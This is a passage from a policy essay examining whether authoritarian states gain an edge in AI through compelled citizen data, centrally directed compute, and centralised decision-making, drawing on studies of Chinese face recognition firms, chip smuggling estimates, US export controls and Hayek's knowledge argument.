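The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, provides some evidence. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites soon cut the number of outside technology companies they used by about 15%. They tended to drop the smaller ones, so the market became about 17% more concentrated. By the end of 2018, however, websites were using as many as before. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of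 the apps in Google's store disappeared and that the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the missing apps would perhaps have had few users.

Other rules affect large holders most because they limit how a company can combine the data it already has. In 2019, Germany's competition authority barred Facebook from merging data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites with people's Facebook accounts unless they freely agreed. Such a rule barely affects a small company with one product, because it has nothing to merge.

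Privacy regulators have also delayed AI training. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train models on the public posts of European adults after the Irish regulator asked it to. Meta went ahead in May 2025, after giving people a way to object.

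## Does access to citizens' data help authoritarian states build AI?

A government can require data from everyone, while a company can collect it only from people it reaches through its own or its partners' products. People have to register births, file tax returns and carry identity documents, and few can avoid street cameras. Privacy law may stop a company from combining the data it holds, but an authoritarian government can link its records without the courts stopping it, and can give them to any company it chooses. If AI improves with such data, authoritarian states might have an advantage that neither large technology firms nor democracies could match.

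China provides most of the evidence. Li Keqiang, when he was premier, said that government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data.

### How police footage reaches companies

Chinese police forces buy AI from private firms, which often need police data to do the work. In 2018, for example, a city police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A firm that supplies such a system may get video from street cameras, and perhaps portraits labelled with names. The supplier can use this data to train an algorithm that matches faces across cameras, then adapt the algorithm for shops that want to track their customers.

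Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested whether firms with access to citizens' data later release more commercial products. They identified 7,837 Chinese face recognition firms, searched about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and found that 1,095 of the firms had won at least one.

The researchers could not see what data each firm received, so they estimated it from the number of cameras. For each prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, they divided the number of high-resolution cameras the local government had bought by the population. More cameras per person means more views of the same face, which makes better training data. They called a police contract "data-rich" if the prefecture was above the median when it awarded the contract, and "data-scarce" if it was below.

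The researchers counted products using the official register in which Chinese firms must record new software and major upgrades. They used a neural network to sort the products by intended customer. Its classifications matched human labels about 72% of the time.

### How much did the extra data help?

A police contract brings a firm money, experience and contacts as well as data, so only comparing firms before and after a contract would mix their effects. The researchers therefore used a triple-difference design, which also compares firms that have won a contract with firms that have not yet won one, and data-rich contracts with data-scarce ones. If both kinds of contract bring similar money and contacts, the last comparison isolates the effect of the extra data.

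After allowing for industry-wide trends, firms with data-scarce contracts had released about 5.8 more commercial products three years later. Firms with data-rich contracts had released about 7.7 more:

7.7 − 5.8 = 1.9 extra products

The increase is 20.2% of the number of products the firms had released before the contract. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 0.8 to 2.9 extra products. The firms also released 2.9 extra products for government customers, so the police work did not crowd out their commercial work.

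The researchers tested several other explanations:

| Other explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Better firms won the data-rich contracts | Looked for faster growth before the contract, and allowed for each firm's age, funding and earlier output |
| Data-rich contracts paid more, came from richer places or involved different work | Allowed for the contract's value, local income and the wording of the contract |
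| Winning the contract improved the firm's reputation | Looked only at firms whose parent company had already won a government contract |
| Political connections helped | Left out Beijing and Shanghai, then left out contracts from the firm's home province |

The effect remained in every test. Firms with data-rich contracts also produced more software for storing and managing data, so they may have learned to handle large datasets. Allowing for this barely changed the result.

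This is good evidence that police data helped face recognition firms, but the effect is modest. The rise in products after a data-scarce contract was about three-quarters as large as the rise after a data-rich one. Some of that shared rise may also come from data, since even a prefecture with few cameras has some footage. The number of products is also a poor measure of their quality. All the firms were in China, so the study does not show that authoritarian states do better than democracies, a question Beraja and colleagues leave open.

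### Unrest, police purchases and innovation

In a follow-up study, *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) looked at why police forces buy the technology. They matched police contracts with 9,267 protests, public demands and threats recorded in news reports between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much something varies, police purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

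Something else, such as an economic slump, might have caused both the unrest and local officials' purchases. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect using unrest that they could predict from the weather and from whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Local officials do not control the weather, so this unrest is less likely to share a hidden cause with their purchases. The effect estimated this way was larger, at 0.35–0.38 standard deviations.

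They used the weather again to test whether the purchases worked. Some weather makes unrest more likely, and they estimated how strongly it did so in places with different amounts of police AI:

effect of weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × S

The effect on unrest is 0.92 where the local police had already bought an average amount of face recognition technology, and 0.69, a quarter smaller, where they had bought one standard deviation more than average. Police purchases of face recognition and cameras together reduced the effect by more than half, but cameras alone did not reduce it. Neither did AI bought by banks, schools and other public bodies, which makes it less likely that well-run places just had both more technology and less unrest. The evidence that purchases reduce unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest leads to purchases, because the estimate for face recognition alone only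 just reaches statistical significance in some versions of the analysis.

The suppliers benefited too. Firms that won a police contract after a period of high local unrest released about 10 more products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%. About five of these were for commercial customers. These firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting, and firms without contracts did not seem to suffer.

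The 48.6% figure covers the effect of everything that comes with a contract, including money, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of data. Firms with police contracts released 9.8 more products than firms with other government contracts in the same places. Adjusting for firm size and contract value reduced this difference to about four products, which could be due to chance in one version of the analysis. The researchers argue that this adjustment may remove part of the real effect, because money is one way a contract helps.

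An authoritarian government that fears protest reliably buys surveillance technology, and its spending can support an industry even if citizens' data adds little. The researchers do not claim that China's AI industry owes its success mainly to repression.

### China's attempt to build a data market

Police contracts reach only some firms, but the Chinese government wants data to circulate much more widely. The table shows the main steps towards this, based on *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a staff paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress.

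| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The government names data as a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology |
| 2021 | Two new laws restrict how companies use data but keep broad powers for the state |
| 2022 | A policy known as the "Data Twenty Measures" sets out rules for data rights and trading |
| 2023 | A new National Data Administration takes charge of developing the data market |
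| 2024 | Companies can start recording data as an asset in their accounts |
| June 2026 | Regulators stop approving new securities backed by data |
| July 2026 | The National Data Administration publishes trial rules for registering data rights |

China IPR's *Data as Intellectual Property* (2026) explains that the 2022 policy creates separate rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to sell products made from it. The policy avoids saying who owns the data. A city could therefore keep its traffic records while a company builds a paid service with them. Officials call one version of this "authorised operation". Fan's *China working to boost 'authorized operation of public data'* (2025) reports that the National Data Administration promised in December 2025 to expand it. The agency's *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"*, which covers 2024–2026, also aims to open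 up data in healthcare, transport and manufacturing, and to train specialised AI models on it.

China has made some progress in sharing data. By 2025, its local and provincial governments had published 478,205 datasets, and Wuhan had used public traffic data to improve the delivery of medicines. But 85% of the data on government platforms was incomplete in 2023, and many of the datasets for sale on local exchanges were duplicates or of poor quality. Companies still exchange most data through private agreements. China's whole data market is estimated at over 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) a year, while each of the largest official exchanges handles only a few billion.

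The state's power to demand data can make companies less willing to share it. China's large technology companies see their data as a competitive advantage, and the crackdown on them that began in 2020 made them warier of state-run exchanges. Firms also worry about breaking security rules that are vague and keep changing. Repression can distort the data too, by changing what citizens and officials report.

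Official targets have also encouraged local governments to use securities backed by data to get around limits on their borrowing. Much of the data was unlikely to earn any money, so regulators stopped approving new securities of this kind.

### Does a large population make China rich in data?

In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee compared China's position in data to Saudi Arabia's in oil. He argued that China's advantage came both from its large population and from its apps, which recorded what people did offline, such as paying in shops, ordering meals and renting bicycles, in more detail than American apps did.

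Citizens' data is useful for recommendations, advertising and delivery, which were once the most profitable uses of AI. It has mattered less for frontier models, which learned mainly from public text and code. Much less of the open web is in Chinese than in English, partly because so much Chinese writing is inside apps that crawlers cannot read. A country's population is also a poor measure of how many users its companies can reach. Meta has more than three billion users, over twice the population of China. India overtook China as the most populous country in 2023 but does not lead in frontier AI.

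Chinese developers have since built some of the strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi. But there is little public evidence that official records or the size of China's population contributed much to this, and developers elsewhere can use most of the same kinds of training data.

In a newer version of the argument, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argues that the scarce data now comes from factories, machines and company records, and that China's huge manufacturing industry could produce a lot of it. This advantage comes from industry rather than from population or surveillance, and companies hold most of the data.

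### What democratic governments hold

Democratic governments also require people to provide tax, health, identity and border records. The main difference is supposed to be in what these governments can do with the records. In Europe, the GDPR covers most public bodies as well as companies, and generally stops them reusing personal data for an unrelated purpose unless a law allows it. In the US, the Privacy Act of 1974 limits when federal agencies can disclose personal records without consent and requires them to give public notice of new uses.

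The US government has tested those limits since 2025. *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026) describes three waves of data consolidation. The first came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. In the second, agencies shared data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In the third, the government tried to use federal data to remove people from voter rolls. Schwartz and Trujillo work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights and considers the consolidation illegal. *How TSA passenger screening became an immigration enforcement tool* (Figueroa, 2026) cites official records showing that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, made a formal agreement with ICE to widen the use of passenger data.

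The best-documented case is SAVE, a system that US agencies have used since 1986 to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. In 2025 the government linked it to Social Security records and let states check voters in bulk. States upload names with dates of birth or Social Security numbers, and the system looks for matching citizenship records. States have used it to check more than 67 million registered voters, according to Democracy Docket's *In blow to Trump, federal judge blocks DHS from using citizenship database*.

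A federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the expanded system broke the Privacy Act and other laws. In September the Supreme Court suspended that ruling while the case continues. The majority in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) reasoned that the challenge will probably fail because a 1996 immigration law lets agencies share citizenship information despite other laws. The case also shows that linking records does not make them accurate. One challenger was a Louisiana voter whose Social Security records did not show that they had become a US citizen.

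Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* that the Privacy Act should cover more data and have independent oversight. In December, a member of Congress introduced the Federal Data Stewardship Act.

A democracy can therefore link citizens' records on a large scale, although opponents can challenge the practice in court and in Congress. This narrows the supposed gap between democracies and authoritarian states. But SAVE looks up records and does not train a model, so it is not evidence that the US has gained an advantage in AI.

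### Which AI systems gain from compulsion?

Face recognition gains the most from access to citizens' data, because police camera footage and identity portraits are close to ideal training data. But developers can also obtain images of faces without compulsion. Clearview AI, a US company, built its face recognition service with billions of photographs copied from the web, and several European regulators fined it for doing so.

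Health AI could gain from large, linked records, and Beraja and colleagues suggest their findings may apply to it, though they did not test this. Their example is from a democracy, the UK, where the National Health Service signed a contract with Amazon for AI medical services. Public trust and consent can also produce good data. Researchers trained Delphi-2M, a model that predicts people's risk of more than 1,000 diseases, on records from about 400,000 British volunteers, then tested it on the records of 1.9 million Danes. From 2029, EU rules will let researchers and companies apply to use health records for purposes that include training AI, and patients will be able to opt out. An authoritarian state could move faster and allow no opt-out, but it would still need accurate records in compatible formats.

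Training robots requires data on physical movement, which governments do not already have. China has opened state-funded centres in Beijing, Shanghai and elsewhere, where people train robots. This advantage comes from public funding, which a democracy could also provide. The most useful recordings for self-driving cars come from sensors on cars that companies operate or sell. Roadside cameras film traffic from a different angle and do not record what the driver did. A government can help more by allowing tests on public roads or by making companies share their recordings.

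Citizens' data, such as street video and tax returns, is of almost no use for training models to write code or prove theorems. A government could order its companies to hand over private code, but someone would still have to write any worked examples that do not yet exist.

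## Can authoritarian states build compute by central direction?

Data centres need land, electricity and loans, and an authoritarian government can direct all three to building them. It can clear a site without years of planning appeals, order a state-owned grid company to connect it, and tell state-owned banks to lend. In the US, grid connections and permits are among the slowest parts of building a data centre, so these powers could be valuable. Chips are harder to obtain by government order, because the best ones depend on foreign suppliers.

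### What the Chinese state can direct

Electricity is the strongest part of the case for central direction. China's annual generation grew from about 5,800 terawatt-hours in 2014 to about 10,100 in 2024. That increase nearly equals total US generation in 2024, which was less than a tenth higher than in 2014. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes electricity as China's single advantage over the US in AI.

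Through its East Data, West Computing plan, launched in 2022, the government also tries to steer data centres away from the eastern cities, where land and power are expensive, to inland regions with plenty of both. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, gives the plan's target for 2025 as 300 exaFLOPS (3 × 10²⁰ operations a second), including ordinary computing as well as AI. A year into the plan, China had 633 large data centres.

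Inner Mongolia, in the north, has attracted some of the biggest projects. Envision, a green technology company, opened a campus in the city of Ulanqab in August 2026 and plans to expand it to 2 gigawatts. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), an article in a state-run newspaper, quotes experts who credit China's institutions, but it also cites the more ordinary attractions of cheap land, cheap electricity and a cool climate. The first 120 megawatts took a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. Some US sites add a gigawatt in about the same time, though a year is still quick for 120 megawatts.

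China's government also funds chipmaking, through a national semiconductor fund that raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or roughly $95 billion in all. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than twice that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The comparison is rough, because the fund pays for factories rather than data centres, and local governments and state banks also contribute. But private companies pay for much of China's AI compute, and they spend far less than their US counterparts. In the same quarter, Alibaba and Tencent together spent less than a tenth as much as the four US companies. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent's capital expenditure that quarter was $12.2 billion, six times as much as a year earlier, and Alibaba's was $7.5 billion.

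Some of the state-backed building was wasteful. Local governments and inexperienced investors rushed into AI data centres in 2023 and 2024, and Chinese news outlets reported in early 2025 that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle. Many centres had unsuitable chips or were too far from their customers, while developers could not get enough of the newest Nvidia chips. Officials can meet a capacity target by building data centres that nobody wants to use. By late 2026 Chinese firms were short of computing power, so the glut has probably shrunk.

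### How much compute does China have?

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to about an eighth, mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's estimate by ownership, just over 5%, excludes smuggled chips. Its estimate by location, about 10%, may include some, because smuggled servers can show up in customs records. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, has the highest of the three estimates, which also counts chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

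ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total, including rented and smuggled chips, is 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold. Without the rented chips, the share falls to about 9%, close to Epoch AI's estimate by location. Without the smuggled chips as well, it is about 7%, compared with Epoch AI's 5%. The three estimates are therefore broadly compatible, but they suit different questions. The ownership figure is the best guide to what Chinese companies could keep if the US cut off every other source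 of compute.

A second ChinaTalk article started instead from the compute that Chinese developers would need to train their models and serve their users, and also reached about 2.8 million. The two analysts worked separately until they had finished, but both relied on a lot of guesswork, so the close match may be partly luck.

Official statistics don't settle the question. China reported 2,592 exaFLOPS of "intelligent computing power" at the end of September 2026, up 146% from a year earlier, according to *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). That equals about 2.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, or half as many if it refers to 8-bit ones.

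### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about as much compute as xAI was using at the time and roughly a third of the compute inside China.

Epoch AI combines two methods to estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted from legitimate supply chains, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Most of these come from two cases. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a US server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia later found at its sites. Epoch AI then adjusts the total for false allegations, chips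 that never reached China, and undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of the trade is detected, and the result is 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each sells, and gives 700,000.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows the true detection rate. Trade records offer some independent support. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

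Central planning plays little part in chip smuggling. Brokers and shell companies do most of it, and the authorities mostly leave them alone because selling these chips is legal inside China. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months, with the purchases hidden inside much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Smuggled chips may be less useful than legal ones in a large cluster because Nvidia won't repair them.

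### Why can't Huawei fill the gap?

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Memory is the tightest limit on China's effort to build compute. When a model generates an answer, the processor must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, so a fast processor with slow memory sits idle most of the time. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces this delay, but US export controls restrict its sale to China, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to mass-produce it.

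Huawei has found ways around the HBM shortage. Half of its 2026 chips use slower memory, which works reasonably well for processing a user's prompt but badly for generating the reply. Another 430,000 chips use stockpiled Samsung memory or HBM smuggled in during 2025. Chinese factories supply enough HBM for only about 240,000 chips. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

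More memory would narrow the gap with Nvidia but not close it. Even if smugglers brought in ten times as much usable HBM as China produced in 2028, Huawei's output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. At that point, the lower performance of each chip would matter more. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so it fits about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

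Huawei compensates for its less powerful chips by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. This uses more electricity, but China has plenty of it.

### A large site with too few good chips

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China and a useful test of how much compute land and power can provide. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to follow the site's construction and found that developers had demolished villages to make room for data centres in the area. They estimate that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world.

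Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 megawatts for computing equipment, or about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. OpenAI's data centres had about 920 per megawatt at the end of 2025, so Huawei needs roughly twice the electricity for the same rated speed. China can supply the electricity, but that makes up for inefficient chips only if Huawei can produce enough of them.

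Central direction did not make Horinger unusually fast to build, either. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building opened in June 2025. The site reached its present size in August 2026, nearly three years after work began. A chip shortage may have slowed it. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, far fewer than Colossus 2 has now.

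### The US rule on rented chips

Chinese firms responded to the shortage by renting chips in other countries. Overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of their AI computing power, according to an analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). The original US controls covered chip sales to China but largely allowed Chinese firms to rent chips abroad, even to train models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, had both loosened and tightened its policy on advanced chips earlier in 2026. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that the government would refuse certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. In May, BIS (2026) issued guidance that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered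 companies outside China too.

The next rule, which the government released on 16 November and put into force three days later, targets rental directly. An announcement by BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which measures a chip as follows:

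TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. That is enough for experiments and modest services but less than 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that connected data centres count as one, so a Chinese developer can't avoid the limit by spreading a training run across linked sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

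The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of smuggling. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, lists two exemptions. Companies with headquarters in the US can still send chips to those five countries if the exporter reports the shipments each month, and online shops and social media companies can still use overseas chips for recommendation systems.

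Chinese companies expect the rule to hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train, and that the restrictions set "everyone back in China". Alibaba warned that growth in its cloud revenue could slow from 53% to between 30% and 45%, and that it might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Bankers have paused a $480 million loan for a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The companies' statements are early reactions, made within days of the announcement. Tencent and Alibaba also said they could run existing models on Chinese chips, so the rule may mainly hurt training.

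The rule may matter even more for the future growth of China's compute than for its present supply. Before the rule came out, IFP projected that the overseas compute available to Chinese firms would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027.

Within China, a chip shortage may strengthen the largest companies. The chipmaker SMIC is working at 98% of its capacity, and DeepSeek, one of the best-known developers, faces a wait of more than a year for the latest chips. An analyst told Kok and colleagues that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba were in the best position because they had invested early in their own data centres. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax would have to rent from these rivals.

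### Why does Beijing turn chips away?

The Chinese government has also reduced the country's supply of compute. According to Kok and colleagues, it withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 Nvidia H200s from Hong Kong and urged companies to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China even though the US had granted it some export licences. The government had already restricted imports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in 2025, after the US lifted its own restrictions.

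An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the blocked shipment had about two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's total 2026 output. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, estimates that 3 million H200s would provide more compute than China could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

Beijing has a reason to accept the loss. Huawei and its competitors need customers to fund their next designs and report faults in their software, but Nvidia still had 55% of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2025, and buyers who could get an H200 would often prefer it. An authoritarian government can force companies to take a worse product now in the hope of a stronger industry later, a trade US hyperscalers would be unlikely to accept. If the stronger industry doesn't develop, the order does more harm than a single company's bad investment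 because it applies to every company.

### Do export controls make China more self-reliant?

Lau expects the US controls to speed up China's chip industry, and many Chinese executives agree. Several companies have already changed suppliers, including the AI chip designer Biren, which has switched to Chinese manufacturers and packaging firms (Yicai Global, *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*, 2026). Tencent is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers (Hindustan Times, *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*, 2026). Alibaba designs its own chips and says they can train very large models. In September it called its new V900 the most powerful AI chip in China (Chan, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026).

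Training on Chinese chips has become much more common. Looking at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that developers had used Western chips for more than 90% of them. The first reported model trained entirely on Chinese hardware appeared only in January 2024. Chi and Xu describe several newer ones:

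- China Telecom, a state-owned company, trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Huawei chips.
- Meituan, a delivery company, trained its LongCat-2.0 model on 50,000 Chinese chips.
- ByteDance completed pre-training of a series of open-weight models on Chinese chips.

These models show that Chinese hardware can handle serious training runs, but the clusters are still modest. By ChinaTalk's conversion, 8,192 of Huawei's 910C chips equal about 6,300 H100s. Meituan's claim is more impressive, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether it is technically plausible. MiniMax's founder gave the company's new model 50 out of 100 and blamed a lack of computing power.

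The self-reliance argument is stronger for a ban on finished Nvidia chips than for restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines. The ban gives Chinese manufacturers guaranteed customers, but the restrictions make it harder for them to produce chips to sell. SMIC is almost at full capacity, so extra orders mostly lengthen its queue until it can add capacity. China was also trying to become self-reliant long before the US introduced its broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, so not all of its progress since then is a response to them.

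### The Gulf: money and energy, but foreign chips

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are authoritarian monarchies with state investment funds, cheap energy and rulers who can approve a project quickly. They don't make advanced chips, so they have sought a partnership with the US.

Authoritarian states in the Gulf are planning large data centres. The UAE announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, with the first gigawatt intended for OpenAI and its partners. The UAE's national security adviser chairs G42, the company building the campus. Saudi Arabia set up a state-owned company, Humain, to build data centres.

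US conditions shape both programmes. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment and sell its stakes in Chinese companies. In November 2025 the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips to each of the two companies, subject to security and reporting requirements. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, each approval covered slightly more compute than the whole Horinger site. The November 2026 rule still requires a licence for chips going to either country, and its limit on serving Chinese customers applies in both.

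Gulf rulers can therefore gain compute faster than China's government can, but Washington can change the terms, and US companies will use much of the compute. The 2026 war in Iran added a physical risk. In April, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for Gulf oil, probably wouldn't derail worldwide compute growth but could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

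### Regime type or access to chips?

Russia is highly centralised and has plenty of cheap gas, but it has very little AI compute. The fastest Russian machine on the Top500 list of supercomputers, built by the internet company Yandex in 2021, has 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips, with about as much computing power as 500 H100s. Russia has no factory that can make advanced AI chips, and Western sanctions since 2022 have cut off most legal imports. The US is also trying to stop Russia from using such chips remotely. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires applicants for certain export licences to list any remote users in Russia, China, Iran and several other countries.

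Access to the supply chain explains these differences better than regime type does. The governments of China, the Gulf monarchies and Russia can all direct land, power and credit to a single purpose, yet their compute varies widely. China has a large electronics industry and some access to foreign chips, the Gulf states have US licences, and Russia has neither a large electronics industry nor US licences. Compute varies just as much among democracies, since the US dominates AI compute and most of the others have very little. India, a democracy, has more people than China but far less compute. It is also much poorer, so the comparison is weak evidence about central direction.

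Regime type still matters indirectly. The US restricts chips for China partly because it regards the Chinese government as a military rival, and a democratic China might have faced fewer controls, so China may have lost more compute through authoritarian rule than it has gained through central direction. That balance could change if Chinese factories learn to make more advanced chips and enough memory, because electricity and land would then matter more. Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei to catch up with Nvidia this decade.

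## Does AI make centralised rule work better?

A government can use AI without building frontier models, so China's shortage of chips is not enough to show whether AI favours centralised rule. That depends on whether rulers who can collect and analyse far more information will govern better or only find it easier to stay in power.

The best-known argument that AI favours centralised rule challenges the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no central authority can run an economy well, because the knowledge it needs is scattered among millions of people. A shipper, for example, knows which vessels are about to sail half empty. He thought a central planner's statistics could not capture such "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". Prices let people benefit from one another's knowledge without anyone collecting it. If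 tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and every factory that uses tin has a reason to use less, even if nobody there knows the cause.

Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, describes democracy and dictatorship as two systems for processing data. His argument has four steps:

1. Dictatorships such as the Soviet Union made worse decisions than democracies partly because nobody at the centre could process enough information.
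2. AI can process enormous amounts of information in one place.
3. Machine learning works better with more data, and a dictatorship that ignores privacy can collect more.
4. Concentrating information and power, once the main handicap of dictatorships, may therefore become their decisive advantage.

Harari extended the argument in his 2024 book *Nexus*, where he also warned that dictatorships are bad at correcting their own mistakes and that an algorithm could come to control a ruler who relied on it.

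Processing power can make centralised rule work better only if the information is true and rulers are willing to act on bad news.

### Can a centre process enough information?

Very large firms are a useful test, because their headquarters plan much of what happens inside them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a headquarters with many local managers, such as a chain of cafés. If the managers cannot pass on what they know, the model favours leaving them in control, because a manager who owns a café has more reason to learn what its customers like. If AI can record that knowledge and send it to headquarters, central control is better whenever:

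λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

Coordinating the cafés makes each manager's effort λ times as valuable. Without headquarters, that effort would keep a fraction α of its value. Suppose there are 100 cafés (N = 100) and α is 0.5. If headquarters can process information from only ten of them (K = 10), λ has to exceed about 15 to guarantee that central control is better. If it can process information from all 100 (K = 100), λ only has to exceed about 1.5.

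Some firms centralised decisions in this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to instruct each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its shops by satellite in 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each shop would stock. Hayek's objection therefore applies inside large firms, but computers weakened it there decades ago.

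AI can also move knowledge away from headquarters. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that a franchise's head office often knows more than its local managers about marketing and supply chains. A café owner who could get that knowledge from AI might not need the franchise. Goldfarb also questions whether a model of one organisation supports conclusions about command economies.

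Walmart's success at planning seems to be weak evidence that a government could plan an economy without markets, because Walmart plans inside one. It can see what suppliers and competitors charge, and unhappy customers can go elsewhere. Its sales records are also fairly reliable, since shoppers have little reason to buy things they don't want. A government that abolished markets would lose most of this information, however good its computers were.

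Markets may not keep information dispersed either. In a 2023 column, published in Khaleej Times as *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu noted that Alphabet and Microsoft, which were then leading the development of generative AI, were in the business of centralising information.

### Does the centre receive the truth?

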